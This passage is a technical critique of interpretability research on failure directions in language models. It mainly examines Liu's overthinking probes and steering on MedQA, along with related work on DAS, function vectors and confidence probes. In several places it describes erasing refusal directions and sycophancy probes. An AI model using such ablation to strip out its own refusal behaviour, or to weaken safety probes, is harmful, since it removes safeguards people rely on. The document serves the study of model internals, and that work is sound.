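All these measures use the ordinary dot product, but training does not determine which inner product to use. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show this for a model's final layer in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The probability of the next word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ), where λ is the final hidden state and γ is the output vector for y. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transpose of A's inverse, the products λ·γ and the predictions stay the same, but the angles between the γ vectors can change. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it does not favor the old angles over the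 new ones.

*Whitening* is a common change of coordinates that rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction. It multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. Whitening can move the same two directions closer to perpendicular or closer to parallel, depending on the covariance. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. If the states have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and the cosine falls to 0.24. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the cosine rises to 0.91. In Liu's study, the overthinking vector had a cosine of 0.86 with its whitened version, an angle of about 31°.

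Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular. Under some assumptions, whitening the output vectors achieves this. In LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges this evidence. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) summarise the objection that directions in high dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening can itself produce the effect. Park and colleagues also leave open how their approach carries over to the intermediate layers, where most failure probes work.

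Yao and colleagues show that rotating or uniformly scaling vectors preserves the cosines between them, but changing coordinates in general does not. Inside an attention head, one can multiply the query vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in the key vectors without changing what the model computes, so the angles between keys are not a property of the model's function. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there. But anyone who interprets those cosines still assumes that the ordinary dot product is the relevant one.

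A low cosine between a probe and a contrast vector may reflect the scale of the coordinates, because rescaling changes the two vectors differently. Suppose both are (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 1. If we divide the first coordinate of every state by 3, the contrast vector becomes (0.2, 0.8). To keep the probe's scores the same, we have to multiply its first weight by 3, which gives (1.8, 0.8). The dot product of the two vectors is still 1, but their cosine is now 0.62.

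### The specificity ratio

Liu introduces a further measure, the *specificity ratio*. Appendix A.7 of the paper defines a shared axis as the mean of the contrast vectors for the three failure types. The ratio for one type is the share of its contrast vector's squared length that lies off this axis:

specificity ratio = 1 − cos²(contrast vector, shared axis)

A ratio of 0 means that the vector lies entirely along the shared axis. Liu repeated the measurements on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

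| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.820 | 0.339 |
| Average specificity ratio | 0.119 | 0.414 |
| Ratio for overthinking | 0.119 | 0.152 |

Liu concludes from the ratios for overthinking that 85% to 88% of the signal overlaps with "task-critical computation". By contrast, a direction for refusing harmful requests has a ratio of 0.999 on Llama. However, Liu's figures for overthinking on Llama are inconsistent. Liu gives 0.119 both as the average and as the figure for overthinking, but elsewhere writes "at most 0.21". The stated 4.7-fold gap between refusal and overthinking fits 0.21 better, since 0.119 would give an 8.4-fold gap.

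How much does the ratio add to the cosines? The following derivation is not in Liu's paper, but uses only its definitions. Take k unit vectors with the same cosine c between every pair, and let m be their mean. The dot product of any one of them with m is

(1 + (k − 1)c)/k,

since the vector contributes 1 with itself and c with each of the others. The squared length of m is the average of these dot products, so it is the same number. The squared cosine between a vector and m is the dot product squared, divided by the squared length of m, which is again the same number. Therefore

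specificity ratio = 1 − (1 + (k − 1)c)/k = (k − 1)(1 − c)/k.

With k = 3 and c = 0.82, the formula gives 2 × 0.18/3 = 0.12, and Liu reports 0.119. The ratio follows from the cosines, so it is not independent evidence. This still holds when averaging over layers, because the vectors from all the layers are stacked (Appendix A.7), and the cosine between two stacked vectors is the average of their cosines at each layer. If the pairwise cosines are unequal, the formula gives an upper limit on the average ratio. For Qwen, the limit is 0.44 and the reported ratio is 0.414.

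The formula also shows that the ratio can be well below 1 even when the failure types are unrelated. Three perpendicular contrast vectors would have a ratio of 0.67, because each vector is part of the mean it is compared with. Three failure types with unrelated averages would have a ratio of only 0.33, because their contrast vectors share the correct average and so have cosines of 0.5. The ratio also depends on the number of types. If every pair of contrast vectors has a cosine of 0.82, the ratio is 0.09 for two types and 0.16 for ten.

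The overlap also depends on how the directions are found. Liu's probes for the three failure types, which used the same runs and labels as the contrast vectors, had pairwise cosines between 0.23 and 0.54. For these cosines, the formula gives ratios between 0.31 and 0.51.

### The refusal direction

Refusal was not one of the three vectors in the mean, so the limit of 0.67 does not apply to it, and its ratio of 0.999 is not directly comparable with 0.119. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an expected squared cosine of 1/4096 with any fixed axis, so its expected ratio is about 0.9998. This calculation is also not in the paper, and the figure would be even closer to 1 with vectors stacked over all the layers. Refusal's reported cosine with the shared axis, 0.014, is the size expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions.

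So refusal's score means its direction has little to do with the medical failures. It doesn't show that refusal has a direction to itself, since the measure doesn't compare refusal with anything else the model represents. Liu suggests the ratio as a possible check before trying to steer, but a random direction would pass that check as easily as refusal did. Liu notes that the suggestion rests on two cases.

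Liu also recalculated the ratios after adding refusal to the mean as a fourth vector. The ratio for overthinking rose from 0.119 to 0.335 and the ratio for refusal fell to 0.851, although the model had not changed. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because three vectors with cosines of 0.82 with one another and a fourth almost perpendicular to them should give ratios of about 0.22 for overthinking and 0.88 for refusal.

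### The shuffled baseline

Liu tested whether 0.119 is unusually low by repeating the following step 10,000 times: shuffle the failure types among the 6,000 failed runs and recompute the ratio. The shuffled ratios averaged 0.370, with a standard deviation of 0.155, and none was as low as 0.119. Liu concludes that overthinking lies closer to the shared axis than an arbitrary group of failures would.

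A shuffled average of 0.370 is surprisingly high. Each shuffled group is a random sample of 2,000 from the same 6,000 runs, so all three groups should have almost the same average state. Their contrast vectors should then be almost identical, and the ratio should be near 0.

In the paper's comparison of sample sizes at temperature 0.8, a vector from 1,111 correct and 869 failed runs had a cosine above 0.99 with the full vector. Groups of 2,000 failed runs should do at least as well. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a ratio of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02.

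The other is a separate shuffling test, in which the average distance between the real failure types was 3.38, or 2.4 times the shuffled value of about 1.41. The real distance is close to what the cosines imply for contrast vectors stacked over 32 layers, √(2 × 32 × 0.18) = 3.39. By the same calculation, the shuffled distance corresponds to a cosine of 0.97, for which the earlier formula gives a ratio of 0.02.

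Liu did not run these checks, but their results agree with each other and differ from the reported baseline of 0.370. If the true baseline is about 0.02, the observed 0.119 is above it, and the conclusion reverses. The three types would then be more distinct from one another than random groups of failures are, as the distance test and the better-than-chance classification of failure types also indicate. Appendix A.7 does not explain the 0.370. It is close to the 0.33 expected when all the averages are unrelated, so the shuffle may not have worked as described.

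### The missing task direction

Liu infers the overlap with the task computation rather than measuring it, and a correct baseline would not change that. The shared axis is an average of correct-minus-failed vectors, so it is itself a contrast between correct and incorrect runs. The calculation does not include any direction that the model is known to use for answering medical questions.

Suppose that World A, where the model has a separate error flag, has three types of failure. Each sets the flag e to 1 and shifts its own coordinate by 0.47, while the task coordinate t stays at 2. Before scaling, each contrast vector is then −1 on the flag and −0.47 on its failure's coordinate. The cosine between any two of these vectors is 1/(1 + 0.47²) = 0.82 and the ratio is 0.12, as for Llama, but each vector's cosine with the task direction is 0. If the failures lowered t by 1 instead of setting the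 flag, the cosines between the vectors and the ratio would be the same, but the shared axis would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the task direction.

Liu saw another circularity in that overthinking runs are among the incorrect runs that help define the shared axis. To avoid this, Liu subtracted the average knowledge error from the average overthinking run, which involves no correct runs, and found that the difference had a cosine of 0.86 with the correctness axis. The whitening result is also 0.86, but it is a separate measurement. The two types of failure therefore differ mostly along the line that separates correct from incorrect runs. The cosine would be 0 if both averages were at the same position along that line, so the positive value means that overthinking runs are, on average, closer to the correct runs along it than knowledge errors are.

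That could reflect how Liu defined the types. The model's accuracy was 78.3% on the overthinking questions and about 28% on the others, so the difference between the types may partly encode difficulty. But at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe could tell overthinking from the other failures with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. This is evidence against difficulty being the whole explanation. Either way, the correctness axis is a contrast between outcomes, so the cosine of 0.86 doesn't directly measure the computation that produces them.

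Measuring the overlap would require finding the task directions independently. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B (Liu used the version tuned to follow instructions) for a much simpler task, answering questions such as which month comes six months after August. They trained a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the answer predictably. For example, inserting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Swaps made just before the MLP at layer 18 worked more than 95% of the time, and the best subspaces for months had eight dimensions.

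With a subspace like that, one could compute the overlap of a failure direction v for the same task as the squared length of Uᵀv, where the columns of U span the subspace. The random baseline would be 8/4096, or about 0.002. This would be much harder for medical questions, because nobody has a comparable account of how the model reaches a diagnosis.

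## Do directions that look separate also act separately?

Even if the task directions for medical questions turned out to be perpendicular to a failure direction, the two could still affect each other through layer normalisation or through any later layer, which can mix them.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Erasing the coordinate along one direction doesn't immediately change the coordinate along a perpendicular direction, but it can change it one layer later. Suppose a state has coordinates a and b along two perpendicular directions, and the next layer adds ReLU(a − 1) to b, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The state (3, 1) then becomes (3, 3). If we erase a first, the state is (0, 1) and the next layer leaves it unchanged, so b ends at 1 instead of 3. If a had started at 0.5, erasing it would not have changed b, so a test on only a few states could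 miss the dependence.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard than being perpendicular, called *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected, counting both linear and nonlinear effects across layers. In the example, a and b are perpendicular but not independent. Earlier work had suggested that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, but Wollschläger and colleagues report several such directions that are independent by this standard.

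They find these directions by gradient descent instead of taking a contrast vector. The training rewards a direction if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. It also penalises any change that erasing the direction causes in replies to harmless requests. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing the contrast vector lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while erasing the trained direction lowered it to 51.4. Across seven models, the trained directions reduced this side effect by 40% on average. So part of the damage came from the choice of direction, not from the loss of refusal. The same could be true of the damage Liu caused by erasing a failure direction, since Liu did not search for a direction with fewer side effects.

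Perpendicular directions can also share a function. Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of perpendicular vectors in which every vector controls refusal, as does any sum of them with non-negative weights. This could happen if, for example, a model refuses whenever ReLU(a + b − 1) is positive, where a and b are its coordinates along two perpendicular directions. At (1, 1) the model refuses, and setting either coordinate to zero makes it comply. At (0, 0) it complies, and adding 2 to either coordinate makes it refuse.

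### Accurate probes that miss the computation

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared the information a probe can decode from a model's states with the information the model's answers depend on. They asked models how many days lie between two dates, such as 15 March and 22 June. Gemma 2 2B answered 42% of these questions correctly. A linear probe could recover a date's position in the year almost perfectly from the model's states at layer 1 (R² = 0.98).

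Fadnavis and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find the subspace that the answers depend on. In DAS, the researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions, starts from a random subspace, and adjusts it by gradient descent according to how interventions on it change the model's output, while the model's weights stay fixed. These interventions usually swap the subspace's contents between prompts, much as Feucht and colleagues did for calendar months. Fadnavis and colleagues instead erased the subspace and tracked the negative log-probability of the correct answer.

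The paper is inconsistent about what they did with that number. The main text has them minimising it, which would find the subspace whose removal does the least harm. An appendix describes the search as maximising the damage. The final losses it reports are also negative, which is impossible for a negative log-probability, so they probably flipped the sign and maximised the damage. That reading fits the results for Gemma 2 2B, where every subspace in the table has four dimensions:

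| Erased subspace | Lost accuracy | Mean angle to the DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.6 pp | 87.9° |
| Random | 0.04 pp | 87.6° |
| Top principal components | 18.5 pp | 86.7° |
| DAS | 42 pp | 0° |

Erasing the DAS subspace left the model with no correct answers, while erasing the probe's subspace made almost no difference. DAS erasure had a similar effect in three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, where accuracy fell from 44–51% to 6% or less. On single-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, the probe made no errors, but erasing its subspace did not reduce the model's accuracy. Erasing the DAS subspace reduced it by 68 points.

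A subspace trained to do damage will do more damage than a probe, so the large drop isn't surprising by itself. But the damage seems fairly specific. Erasing the same four dimensions left simple sums and counting at 100% accuracy, although it lowered accuracy by 10 points on questions about removing items from a collection. The share of the state's length that was erased can't fully explain the drop. The DAS subspace held 19% of the length and a random one only 4%, but erasing 50 learned features that held 58% lowered accuracy by just 11.5 points.

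It is less clear that the DAS subspace carries the calculation. Erasing it reduced accuracy to zero because the model no longer began any of its replies with a number. The features closest to the subspace at layer 1 respond to forms of the verb "to be", as in "how many days *are* there". Erasing the subspace may therefore have stopped the model from recognising what kind of answer was needed. A swap would be a better test because it could show whether the subspace carries information about a particular duration.

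The result for the probe is better supported. Erasure with LEACE, a method designed to remove every linear trace of a property, did not lower accuracy either. Fadnavis and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of another model, Pythia 1.4B, and recovered the date with an R² of 0.956, although a network with random weights can't be calculating durations. The prompt contains the dates, so a probe can read them from any network that preserves its input. Failure isn't written in the prompt in the same way, so a failure probe is less vulnerable to this problem, except where it relies on the question's difficulty.

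This mismatch is to be expected because a probe's weights depend on how the states vary, while the effect of erasing a direction depends on how later layers use the states. The paper argues that the probe's direction and the direction with the largest effect are the same only in a special case.

The angle between a probe and the causal subspace, which Fadnavis and colleagues recommend reporting, does not by itself show how much damage erasing the probe's direction will do. In their table, the top principal components are within a degree of the random angle, yet erasing them lowered performance by 18.5 points. By the earlier formula, erasing v changes the value on a task direction u by (u·v)(v·h), so the change can be large even when the overlap u·v is small. At 86.7°, u·v is about 0.06, so the change is about 0.06 if v·h is 1 and about 3 if v·h is 50. Their formula linking angle to damage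 assumes that states vary equally in every direction, but they estimate that the variation in their date states is concentrated in about 12 of the 2,304 dimensions.

Some accurate probes read a direction that the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues erased the whole direction of their truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, and 18.1% of the model's answers flipped, compared with 0.7% when they removed random features. In networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, however, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that erasing probe directions had about the same effect as erasing random ones.

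### Steering without a readable answer

The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a direction changes the output even though a decoder finds no answer in the state. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied *function vectors* for tasks such as finding a word's opposite or a country's capital. Each vector was the mean state on prompts with correct examples minus the mean state on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the state on a new prompt without examples often made the model perform the task.

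Nadaf used the *logit lens* to test whether the answer was already readable. This method applies the model's output step to a state from an earlier layer, as if no layers remained, and lists the most likely next tokens. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on each of six models, for 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful above 10% accuracy, and the answer counted as decodable if the correct token was in the top ten for more than 10% of examples at the best layer. Steering worked without a decodable answer in 10 combinations, while the answer was decodable but steering failed in only three.

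"Not decodable" here means that the logit lens could not read the answer. A small neural network, which Nadaf checked with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, could read it in five of the ten. None of the decoders Nadaf tried could read it in the other five. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next one. If the model wrote "the" before the answer, steering could be scored as a success and the lens as a failure.

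Even without these complications, the two tests measure different things. The lens tests whether the answer can be decoded from an unsteered state, whereas the function vector may carry an instruction to perform the task. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, and the lens could usually decode answers only from about layer 28. The layers in between could use the instruction to compute the answer. So a search limited to directions that predict wrong answers could miss directions that change those answers.

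Nadaf also tested whether the angle between two function vectors predicts how well one works on the other's prompts. Each task had eight prompt wordings, each with its own vector, which gave 4,032 ordered pairs across all tasks and models. Beyond what the task explained, the cosine of that angle explained at most another 1.1% of the variation. Nadaf cites a more extreme case, in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

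### Actual accuracy and stated confidence

A model's chance of being right and its stated confidence are both signals about failure. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate it without giving a solution. The first probe may mostly reflect difficulty, because it was trained on each question's success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

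Two single directions can be perpendicular even if the signals overlap elsewhere, so Miao and Ungar also compared 10-dimensional subspaces. They first reduced the states to 200 principal components, which kept over 96% of the variance. The mean principal angle was between 76.0° and 79.6°, depending on the layer, against 79.1° for random subspaces. That baseline is correct, since random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space are about 79° apart on average. Using the average for a 4,096-dimensional space, about 88°, would wrongly suggest considerable overlap. At most, the measured subspaces overlap slightly more than random ones in some layers, since 76.0° is 3.1° below a baseline whose reported spread is 0.8°.

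Miao and Ungar computed a contrast vector between high and low confidence and another between high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two vectors reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. They conclude that reasoning makes the two directions oppose each other.

The cosine could also turn negative without any change in the directions the model uses. Suppose the model stores accuracy and confidence on two perpendicular coordinates, each of which is 1 or −1 equally often, and the correlation between them is ρ. Runs with high accuracy then have an average confidence of ρ, and runs with low accuracy have −ρ. The contrast vector for accuracy is (2, 2ρ) and the one for confidence is (2ρ, 2), so

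cosine = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

A correlation of about −0.35 is enough to give −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that joint prompts inflate confidence on the questions that are hardest for the model, which would produce a negative correlation.

Their steering result is more direct evidence of entanglement. When they steered the model's stated confidence during joint replies, its accuracy fell, and larger changes in confidence lowered it further. Steering by the same amount in a random direction might also have lowered accuracy, so the size of the effect should be judged against that. With the confidence-only prompt, steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. But the model wasn't solving the problems in those runs, so they can't show whether changing confidence leaves problem-solving intact.

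### Double dissociation

The most convincing evidence that two subspaces act separately is a *double dissociation*, in which suppressing subspace A harms function A but not function B, and suppressing subspace B does the reverse. Both results are needed, because if an intervention harms only one function, that function may just be more fragile. If erasing a subspace harms nothing, as with the date probe, the subspace may have no function. Fadnavis and colleagues would have a much stronger case for two separate systems if erasing the probe's subspace had stopped the model from naming the month of a date but left its durations correct.

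In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) describe a system that seems well suited to this test. They trained small transformers to predict the rolls of biased dice. For each die in the training data, they define a task vector as the mean state after a long sequence of its rolls, minus the mean over all dice. When the rolls come from a familiar die, the network's state contains a weighted mixture of these vectors, and each weight approximates the probability that the rolls came from the corresponding die. When the die is unfamiliar, the network instead relies on how often each face has come up. It holds this information in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. This subspace develops only if the training data includes enough different dice.

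Yan and colleagues also prove that the network's states must leave the task-vector subspace if the correct predictions for new tasks vary in many more ways than that subspace has dimensions. The proof doesn't require the states to leave at a right angle, and neither the proof nor the angle shows that the two subspaces have separate functions. If they do, suppressing the task-vector subspace should harm only predictions for familiar dice, and suppressing the other subspace should harm only those for unfamiliar dice.

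Such a test has to be run at each layer, because a subspace may matter at one layer and not at another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, a probe on the full state was accurate at every layer, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. Someone who erased the subspace only at layer 20 might have concluded that the model never used it.

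Miao and Ungar report something close to a double dissociation, but in probes rather than in the model's behaviour. When they removed the accuracy subspace from recorded states, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R². When they removed the confidence subspace, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Removing a signal's own subspace reduced its probe's R² to about 0. This shows that most of the information about each signal is in a separate subspace, but not whether later layers use the two signals separately.

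For a failure signal and a task, the corresponding test would have these results if the two were separate:

| Intervention | Accuracy of the answers | Failure signal |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the failure subspace | Unchanged | Lost |
| Erase the task subspace | Falls | Still marks the runs that failed originally |

World A would pass because its error flag is separate, but World B would fail because its one useful coordinate carries both the answer and the signal. The bottom-right entry refers to the original failures because erasing the task subspace may make every answer wrong, leaving no successes to compare with the failures.

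In world A, though, no later layer uses the flag, so erasing it changes the probe's reading but not what the model does. To show that a flag has a function, researchers would need to find a behaviour that depends on it, such as going back to correct a mistake. They would also need to measure that behaviour while the model is solving the task, since Miao and Ungar saw steering interfere with accuracy only when the model was doing both jobs at once.

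## Does adding or removing a failure direction damage correct answers?

If a failure signal is separate from the task computation, erasing its direction should not make the model's correct answers wrong. We can test this by erasing the direction, asking the same questions again and checking whether accuracy falls. But almost any change to a network's hidden states can lower its accuracy, and a model that picks its words partly at random gets a slightly different score on each run. Without controls, we can't conclude much from the result, whether or not accuracy falls.

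### Random directions

The most useful control is to repeat the intervention with random directions. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports such a test on 72 altered prompts on which a model failed. Shifting the model's hidden state halfway towards its state on the clean version of the same prompt corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random shifts of the same length corrected 2.8%, and random shifts perpendicular to the correction corrected 1.6%, so the direction of the shift mattered as well as its length. However, each prompt had its own correction vector, so the result doesn't show that any single direction repairs failures across prompts.

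Steering a model along random directions can also reduce its accuracy. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of four models, averaged over 11 tasks, by 8 to 33 points.

A control that changes nothing is also of little help. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) erased a random direction at every layer of an 80-layer model. This changed the text of 42 out of 50 replies, but 19 replies still showed the behaviour under study, compared with 21 before. Erasing the direction fitted to that behaviour reduced the number to 9.

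The number of random directions tested limits how strong the evidence can be that a failure direction does unusual damage. If a failure direction is no different from k random ones, it will do the most damage of the k + 1 with probability 1/(k + 1). With ten random directions, this is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is the smallest p-value that ranking alone can give. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random directions, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. The number of runs also matters. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect of random directions on how often a model declined to answer, but this control used a single run.

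In steering, the experimenter chooses the length of the added vector, so it is easy to give a random vector the same length for comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) rescales its random vectors this way. Erasure subtracts (v·h)v from the state h, and the length of that change depends on how much of h lies along v. In 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the state's length, while the component along a direction estimated from data may be far larger. Erasing one direction of each kind therefore doesn't change the state by the same amount.

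### Repairs, breakages and null results

An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged may have done nothing, or it may have repaired 140 answers and broken 140 others. *McNemar's test* uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong. If the intervention has no overall effect, each of these is equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, so

z = (broken − repaired)/√(broken + repaired)

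should usually lie between −2 and 2. Sampling alone will also repair some answers and break others. To tell how much of the turnover comes from the intervention, one has to run the unmodified model twice and count the changes between those runs.

A result near zero may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. In an *equivalence test*, the researcher decides in advance what size of effect would be negligible, such as 2.5 percentage points, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2.5 and +2.5 points. With only 50 questions, the interval would almost always be too wide to pass.

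Null results also need a *positive control*, an intervention that is expected to work. If steering fails to correct wrong answers but the same code can make the model refuse requests, a bug is less likely to explain the failure.

### Does erasing the direction silence the behaviour?

Researchers often check that a direction detects a behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. *A Necessity Check for Linear Safety Probes*, a 2026 LessWrong post by one independent author, argues that they should also check whether erasing the direction makes the behaviour rarer (*silencing*). Steering can succeed even if the model never uses the direction, because a large enough push along a direction that is only correlated with the behaviour can move the model's state across a decision boundary.

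The author tested directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families, and reports that steering with them worked in every case but erasing them did not. In Gemma-2, erasing the contrast vector for refusal made refusals 3 points more common. The author suggests that a contrast vector captures every average difference between the two groups of prompts used to compute it, including formality and length. If such differences dominate, erasing the vector removes them and leaves most of what determines the behavior.

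The remedy, which the post calls whitening, is to remove the axis along which states vary most within each class and compute the contrast vector again. In Gemma-2, the new vector had a cosine of 0.54 with the original, and erasing the new one lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The resulting rule is to use the original vector if the cosine between the two is at least 0.80, and the whitened one otherwise. The chosen vector is then erased at every token, and it counts as causal only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero.

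The author applied the rule to 22 cells, the post's term for its combinations of model, behaviour and other settings. In 17 of them some direction could silence the behaviour, and the rule found one each time. In the other five it raised an alarm. But the author chose the threshold on these same cells, so the perfect score shows only that the rule fits them, not that it can predict new cases. The cosines fell into two clusters with none between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have sorted the cells the same way. The author is least confident that the threshold carries over to other behaviours.

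The silencing check needs adapting for failure directions. A model refuses because something inside it triggers a refusal, so removing the trigger should make refusals rarer, but removing a failure signal doesn't necessarily make failures rarer. In world A, erasing the flag leaves the number of failures unchanged, and in world B, erasing the task coordinate makes every answer wrong, so neither world passes the check. For a failure direction, it makes more sense to test whether erasing it changes the model's behavior at all, and whether a new probe can still read the signal afterwards.

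### The overthinking label

Liu's medical study applies several of these controls to failure directions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,178 training questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, ten times each, writing out its reasoning. Liu labelled a wrong answer *overthinking* if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to that question were right. Over 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice "overthinking" means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right, whether or not the model thought too much. About 31% of the wrong answers received this label.

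All the wrong answers to such a question got the same label, which Liu presents as a sign of reliability. This mostly follows from the definition, since the success rate is calculated per question. Two clinical students' labels, which agreed with the automatic overthinking label 94% of the time, are better evidence. Longer answers to these questions were also somewhat less accurate (correlation −0.164), which gives the name "overthinking" some support.

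Liu trained a probe to detect overthinking from the final hidden states of 6,000 failed runs, a third of which were labelled as overthinking. The probe was 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "not overthinking". It recognised 90% of the other failures but only 34% of the overthinking ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 62.3%. The abstract wrongly gives 71.6% as the balanced figure. The signal is real but weak. The reported p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶ reflects the sample size, because with 6,000 runs a gain of 4.9 points over the baseline is about eight standard errors.

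This probe separated failures on easy questions from failures on harder ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones, so it is less relevant to correcting answers. Another probe, trained to tell overthinking from correct runs, reached 81.5% accuracy at layer 17. The baseline for that figure depends on which correct runs Liu used. Always guessing "correct" would score 50% with only the 2,000 matched to the overthinking questions, and 75% with all 6,000 in the dataset.

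Length doesn't explain the result for overthinking. After Liu removed the part of the states that length could predict, accuracy was still 71.3%. Keeping all the runs of a question in the same part of the data lowered accuracy by less than a point.

The check for question difficulty is less decisive. The signal's balanced accuracy grows by about 8 points while the model writes, from 54.4% at the end of the prompt to 62.3%. Liu compares the 54.4% with the 71.6%, which is on a different scale, so the growth looks like 17 points. Some of the 8-point growth could still be about difficulty, because the signal may reflect how hard a question is more accurately once the model has worked through it.

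Liu also compared right and wrong runs of the same question, using 208 questions that had mixed outcomes at a lower temperature. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.36 to 0.41 with the original correct-minus-failed vector. A vector contrasting questions the model always got right with questions it always got wrong had a cosine similarity of 0.36 to 0.37 with the original. The original vector is therefore about as close to a difference between questions as to a difference between runs, and intervening on it may affect both.

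### Steering towards correct runs

Liu then tried to correct wrong answers on the 1,273 test questions by adding vectors to the residual stream while the model wrote. The vectors came from five families: contrast vectors, probe weights, contrast vectors at several layers at once, contrast vectors from the end of the prompt, and subspaces of up to five dimensions. Most experiments used layer 16 and a strength of α = 1.5, about 17% of the hidden state's length. The table gives some of the 29 configurations.

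| Steering on Llama-3.1-8B | Change in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast vector for the failure type, α = 1.5 | −0.2 pp | 0.95 |
| The same, α = 3 | +0.2 pp | 0.95 |
| Contrast vectors at five layers, α = 1.5 | −1.6 pp | 0.28 |
| Failure-type vector from the end of the prompt, α = 1.5 | +1.6 pp | 0.24 |
| Overthinking probe, layer 17, α = 1.5 | +1.5 pp | 0.30 |
| The same, α = 3 | −3.8 pp | 0.01 |
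| Axis shared by all failure types, α = 1.5 | −12.1 pp | < 0.001 |

Seven of the 29 configurations significantly reduced accuracy, contrary to the abstract's claim that all 29 had an effect of about zero. Six of those seven pushed every question along a general correctness direction rather than one for a particular failure type. The other 22 configurations changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, and none of the 29 significantly improved it.

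The result in the first row passes the equivalence test because its 90% confidence interval, −2.4 to +2.0, is inside the margin of 2.5 points that Liu set in advance. Liu widened the margin to 3 points for the subspaces, but two of the six subspaces aimed at a particular failure type still didn't pass. The results also don't rule out a modest gain from vectors taken at the end of the prompt, because the 95% interval for the +1.6, calculated from the reported repairs and breakages, runs from about −1 to +4.

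Liu argues that the 29 configurations are much stronger evidence together, because if the true effect were at least 2.5 points, the chance of all of them landing near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. That calculation assumes that the experiments are independent and all have the same true effect. But they used the same questions and overlapping directions, and one method could work while the others fail.

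The average change was only −0.2, but the published percentages imply about 142 repaired answers and 144 broken ones. Many of these changes may come from sampling rather than steering. Vectors from the end of the prompt are almost perpendicular to the others, yet they repaired and broke nearly the same shares of answers. The unsteered model's accuracy also varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run. Comparing two unsteered runs question by question would show how many answers change through sampling alone.

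The wide spread of states within each class limits what a fixed push can do. Liu found that moving each overthinking state by the true difference between the average overthinking state and the average correct state brought only 58% of them closer to the correct average. If the overthinking states are normally distributed along the line between the two averages, with standard deviation s, and the averages are a distance g apart, a state gets closer unless it starts more than g/2 ahead of its own group's average, in which case the push overshoots. The share that gets closer is the standard normal probability of a value below g/(2s), which equals 58% when s is about 2.5g.

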